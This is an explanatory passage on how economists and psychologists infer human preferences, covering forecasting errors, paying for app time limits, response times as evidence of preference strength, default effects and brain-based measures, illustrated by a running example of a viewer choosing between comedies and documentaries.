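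Some participants also said which option they would want themselves to choose, which is closer to a reflective preference. In 28 percent of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. But when Benjamin and colleagues used these answers instead, they still found that expected happiness was important and other things mattered too. So if Dana's choice and her considered judgement conflict, we can't assume that whichever would make her happier is accurate.

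### Disappointment and false beliefs

People also make mistakes about how they will feel. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected to be much happier if they got it. But among people who had already faced the decision, those who had recently got tenure were not reliably happier than those who had been turned down. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of these errors come from the questions, because people forecast how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the errors are real.

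Such errors can make people choose things that disappoint them. In 2015 Meghan Busse and colleagues found that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. A buyer who is disappointed by November may have correctly judged that he wanted to drive with the roof down but overestimated how often he could.

Dana could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she is rested and thinks a documentary on volcanoes has a 90 percent chance of teaching her something. Its expected weight is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so she chooses it over a comedy worth 2, but it covers only what she already knows. Her disappointment doesn't show that she overestimated her desire to learn, because she would have had little to be disappointed about if she hadn't wanted to learn.

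If the film instead taught her a great deal and she felt no satisfaction at all, she would have some reason to doubt that her desire to learn was as strong as she thought. A researcher who uses satisfaction to test a choice or a judgement therefore has to find out whether the person got what they expected, as well as whether they liked it.

### Paying for limits

An economist would find it harder to dismiss Dana's claim that she regrets watching so many comedies if she paid a friend to hide them, because she can say she regrets it without giving anything up. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for this kind of evidence in people's phone use.

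Researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people who reached a limit could not immediately override it.

Without being paid to do so, 78 percent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks of the experiment. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access. According to The Hamilton Project, they were also willing to pay to keep the feature after the experiment ended.

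The researchers also offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. When participants compared this offer with a fixed payment, 24 percent said they valued the offer more highly because they wanted an incentive to cut back. Someone who only wanted money would have no reason to value the incentive.

Setting a time limit is better evidence than a statement of regret because the person loses access when the time runs out. Someone who says "I waste too much time on my phone" may want to sound sensible. By the end, participants also knew what living with the limits was like.

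It also helps estimate how much people wanted their app use limited. A reduction of 22 minutes a day is about 7.7 hours over three weeks, so $4.20 is roughly 55 cents an hour. That is not much, but people who underestimate their self-control problems will also underestimate what a limit is worth to them. Participants without limits slightly underestimated their future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day.

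The evidence still doesn't show that people are right about what they want when they set a limit and wrong when they reach for the phone. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of app use, or 48 minutes a day. But they define a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance, so they treat the advance choice as the standard.

The 48 minutes also include the effects of habit. People paid to cut back used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. Some of the extra use may therefore satisfy a real desire, even if people have that desire only because of their earlier use.

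Other results give some support to the advance choice. People with access to limits said that their screen time had moved closer to their ideal, and that they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them mindlessly. People paid to cut back also reported better concentration, but their happiness and satisfaction with life showed no clear change.

These reports come from people who chose to join the study, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal. Some may have set such limits because the researchers suggested it. A policy brief from Brookings (2026) attributes about a third of use to self-control problems and habit, but it relies on the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

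### Why close choices take longer

How long someone takes to choose can show how strong their preference is, which a single choice can't. On a standard psychological model, the brain accumulates evidence about the options until enough of it favours one. Suppose someone is choosing between two films, and the choice requires 10 units of evidence. If one film is much more attractive, evidence for it may build up at 2 units a second, so the choice takes 5 seconds. If the films are almost equally attractive, it may build up at only half a unit a second, so the choice takes 20.

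*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) notes that response times often fall as preferences get stronger. Oddly, this means that people often spend longest on choices where it matters least which option they pick. The pattern is common in other tasks too. For example, people are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together.

Chabris, Laibson and colleagues asked people to choose between money now and money later. They estimated the participants' impatience once from their choices and once from their response times alone. The two estimates were almost identical.

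Response times could also help show whether Dana's friend, who watches comedies more often than she does, has a stronger preference or just chooses less noisily. If the preference is stronger, the gap between how much the friend wants to watch each film would usually be larger, and the friend would choose faster. Some people are quick at everything, but a researcher can partly allow for this by also timing how long each person takes to answer a simple question about themselves.

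### Recovering a preference from noisy choices

Counting choices can mislead if the noise is lopsided. Suppose that on 60 evenings out of 100 a comedy attracts Dana more than a documentary, always by 1, and on the other 40 a documentary attracts her more, always by 2. She chooses comedies more often, but the average gap is (60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2, which slightly favours documentaries. The logit model avoids this problem only by assuming that the noise is symmetrical.

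In *Time Will Tell* (2018; journal version 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer proved that response times can replace that assumption. Their theorem concerns someone who repeatedly chooses between *x* and *y*. The attraction of each option varies, and the person picks whichever is more attractive at the time. A larger gap in attraction leads to a faster choice, and a gap of a given size leads to the same speed whichever option it favours.

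Let *p*ₓ be the share of choices in which the person picks *x*, and *F*ₓ(*t*) the share of those choices that take no longer than *t*. If

*p*ₓ × *F*ₓ(*t*) ≥ *p*ᵧ × *F*ᵧ(*t*) for every time *t*,

then *x* is on average at least as attractive as *y*. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the person must have picked *x* within it at least as often as *y*. If *x* is strictly ahead for some time limit, *x* is strictly more attractive on average.

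The theorem works because fast choices come from large gaps. If *x* is ahead at every time limit, gaps above any size favour *x* at least as often as they favour *y*, so the average gap can't favour *y*. In the lopsided example, Dana's 40 choices of documentaries would be faster than her 60 choices of comedies. Documentaries would be ahead at short time limits, so the theorem would not let us conclude that she prefers comedies.

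On Dana's tired evenings, a comedy's pull is 2 and a documentary's is 1.5. Passing moods change the documentary's pull by up to 1.5 in either direction, so the comedy's lead is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to +2. Suppose she takes less than 10 seconds when the gap is larger than 1. Over 90 tired evenings, we would expect the following choices.

| | Under 10 seconds | 10 seconds or more | Total |
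|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Documentaries | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Comedies are ahead at every time limit, so the theorem implies that they have the stronger average pull on these evenings. That is correct, since their average pull is 2 and the documentary's is 1.5. But Dana's desire to learn, which has weight 3, is stronger than her desire to be amused, which has weight 2. The moods cancel out because they raise the documentary's pull as often as they lower it. Tiredness lowers it by 1.5 every time, so it still affects the average however carefully we time her choices.

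### How well response times work

Economists tested these methods in an experiment in which 31 people repeatedly chose between a reference snack and each of 17 others. If someone picks both crisps and raisins over the reference snack but picks the crisps faster, we can predict that they will choose crisps over raisins. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that predictions using response times were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for a logit model. When only response times could separate two snacks, about 65 percent of predictions were right, but accuracy rose towards 100 percent as the difference in times grew.

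Researchers have also used the theorem to test whether noise explains inconsistent choices. Alós-Ferrer, Michele Garagnani and Fehr found in 2024 that a sizeable share of apparently circular choices reveal circular preferences, so passing moods can't explain all such choices. A 2025 paper by Castillo and Vitaku found that some reversals caused by what stands out about the options are also not noise. In both papers, however, a preference means the average pull in a particular choice, which may partly come from a steady bias.

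In a February 2026 version of their paper, Benkert and colleagues show that response times can sometimes help with bias too. They use an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The preselected answer was to keep an existing appointment for one group and to remain without one for another, while a third group saw no preselected answer.

The method assumes that the two defaults distort choices by equal amounts in opposite directions. Someone who is truly indifferent will then accept either default, and take equally long to do so. People who accept a default faster than this must really favour it, while those who accept it more slowly would have chosen the other option without the default. The researchers don't know how long an indifferent person takes, but they can find the time that gives the same share of people who truly want the vaccine under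 both defaults.

When the default was no appointment, 34.2 percent chose to remain unvaccinated, compared with 30.3 percent when the default was keeping one. The method estimated that 33.8 percent would remain unvaccinated without a default, and the actual figure was 33.5 percent. Averaging the two groups gave 32.3 percent. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the data, the method was more accurate than both alternatives 55 percent of the time, so its success here was partly luck.

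To correct for Dana's tiredness in the same way, we would need to observe her under some influence that favours documentaries exactly as much as tiredness favours comedies. A good night's sleep wouldn't be enough, because it would only remove the tiredness. Her response times could still be misleading. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that impulses can affect how quickly people choose, regardless of how much they value the options. Dana might pick a comedy quickly because it is always at the top of the screen.

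### Wanting and liking in the brain

Before researchers can use brain activity to measure what an agent desires, they have to know what a signal represents. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which draws an animal towards a reward, from liking, which is the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so their faces give some indication of what they like.

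Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed most of the dopamine system in some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but reacted to sugar as if they still enjoyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through this system. A strong dopamine signal may therefore show that something attracts a person without showing that they will enjoy it.

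Such a signal also does not show that the person wants the thing in the ordinary sense. Berridge also distinguishes the pull of a cue, such as the smell of cigarettes, from a goal that someone has in mind, such as giving up smoking. A smoker can have both at once. Even if desire is a reward signal used in learning, as some theories hold, researchers would still have to show that they were measuring that signal rather than its effect on attention or pleasure.

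### Predicting choices from brain activity

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel recorded brain activity while people looked at items without choosing between them. They then built statistical models of how this activity related to actual choices, so they did not have to decide what each signal meant. The models predicted choices involving new items and new groups of people accurately enough to suggest that the approach is feasible.

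Measuring brain activity could be useful when people have no opportunity to choose. Someone who will never set taxes can't show by choosing a tax rate how much they want an equal society, but their brain might respond differently to descriptions of equal and unequal ones. It is difficult, though, to know how strong a desire a given response represents.

In 1871 the economist William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and proposed estimating them from their effects. *How can neuroscience inform economics* (2004) explains that this seemed circular because feelings were supposed to predict behaviour, but economists could learn about feelings only from behaviour. Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't come from behaviour, but if researchers use choices to calibrate them, errors in those choices can affect the results.

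Suppose Dana's brain responds to learning with strength 3 and to amusement with strength 2, and tiredness doesn't affect either response. If a researcher fits a model of her brain activity to her choices on tired evenings, the model will assign comedies a higher value because she chooses them on those evenings, even though her brain responds to them less strongly. The better the model predicts her evening choices, the more closely it reproduces the effect of tiredness. If the researcher calibrates it on her Sunday judgements instead, it may reproduce the effect of her wish to look cultivated.

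Calibration can sometimes work. People first checked thermometers against their own crude judgements of temperature, and eventually used thermometers to correct those judgements. A researcher could calibrate Dana's brain responses against the choices she makes when rested, and then scan her when tired. If her brain response to documentaries stayed the same while she switched to choosing comedies, this would be some evidence that tiredness interferes with choosing the films she values.

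If the response became weaker, Dana might want to learn less when tired, or the signal might also reflect the effort of watching. Anyone who suspects that she picks documentaries when rested only because she wants to feel cultivated will reject the calibration from the start.
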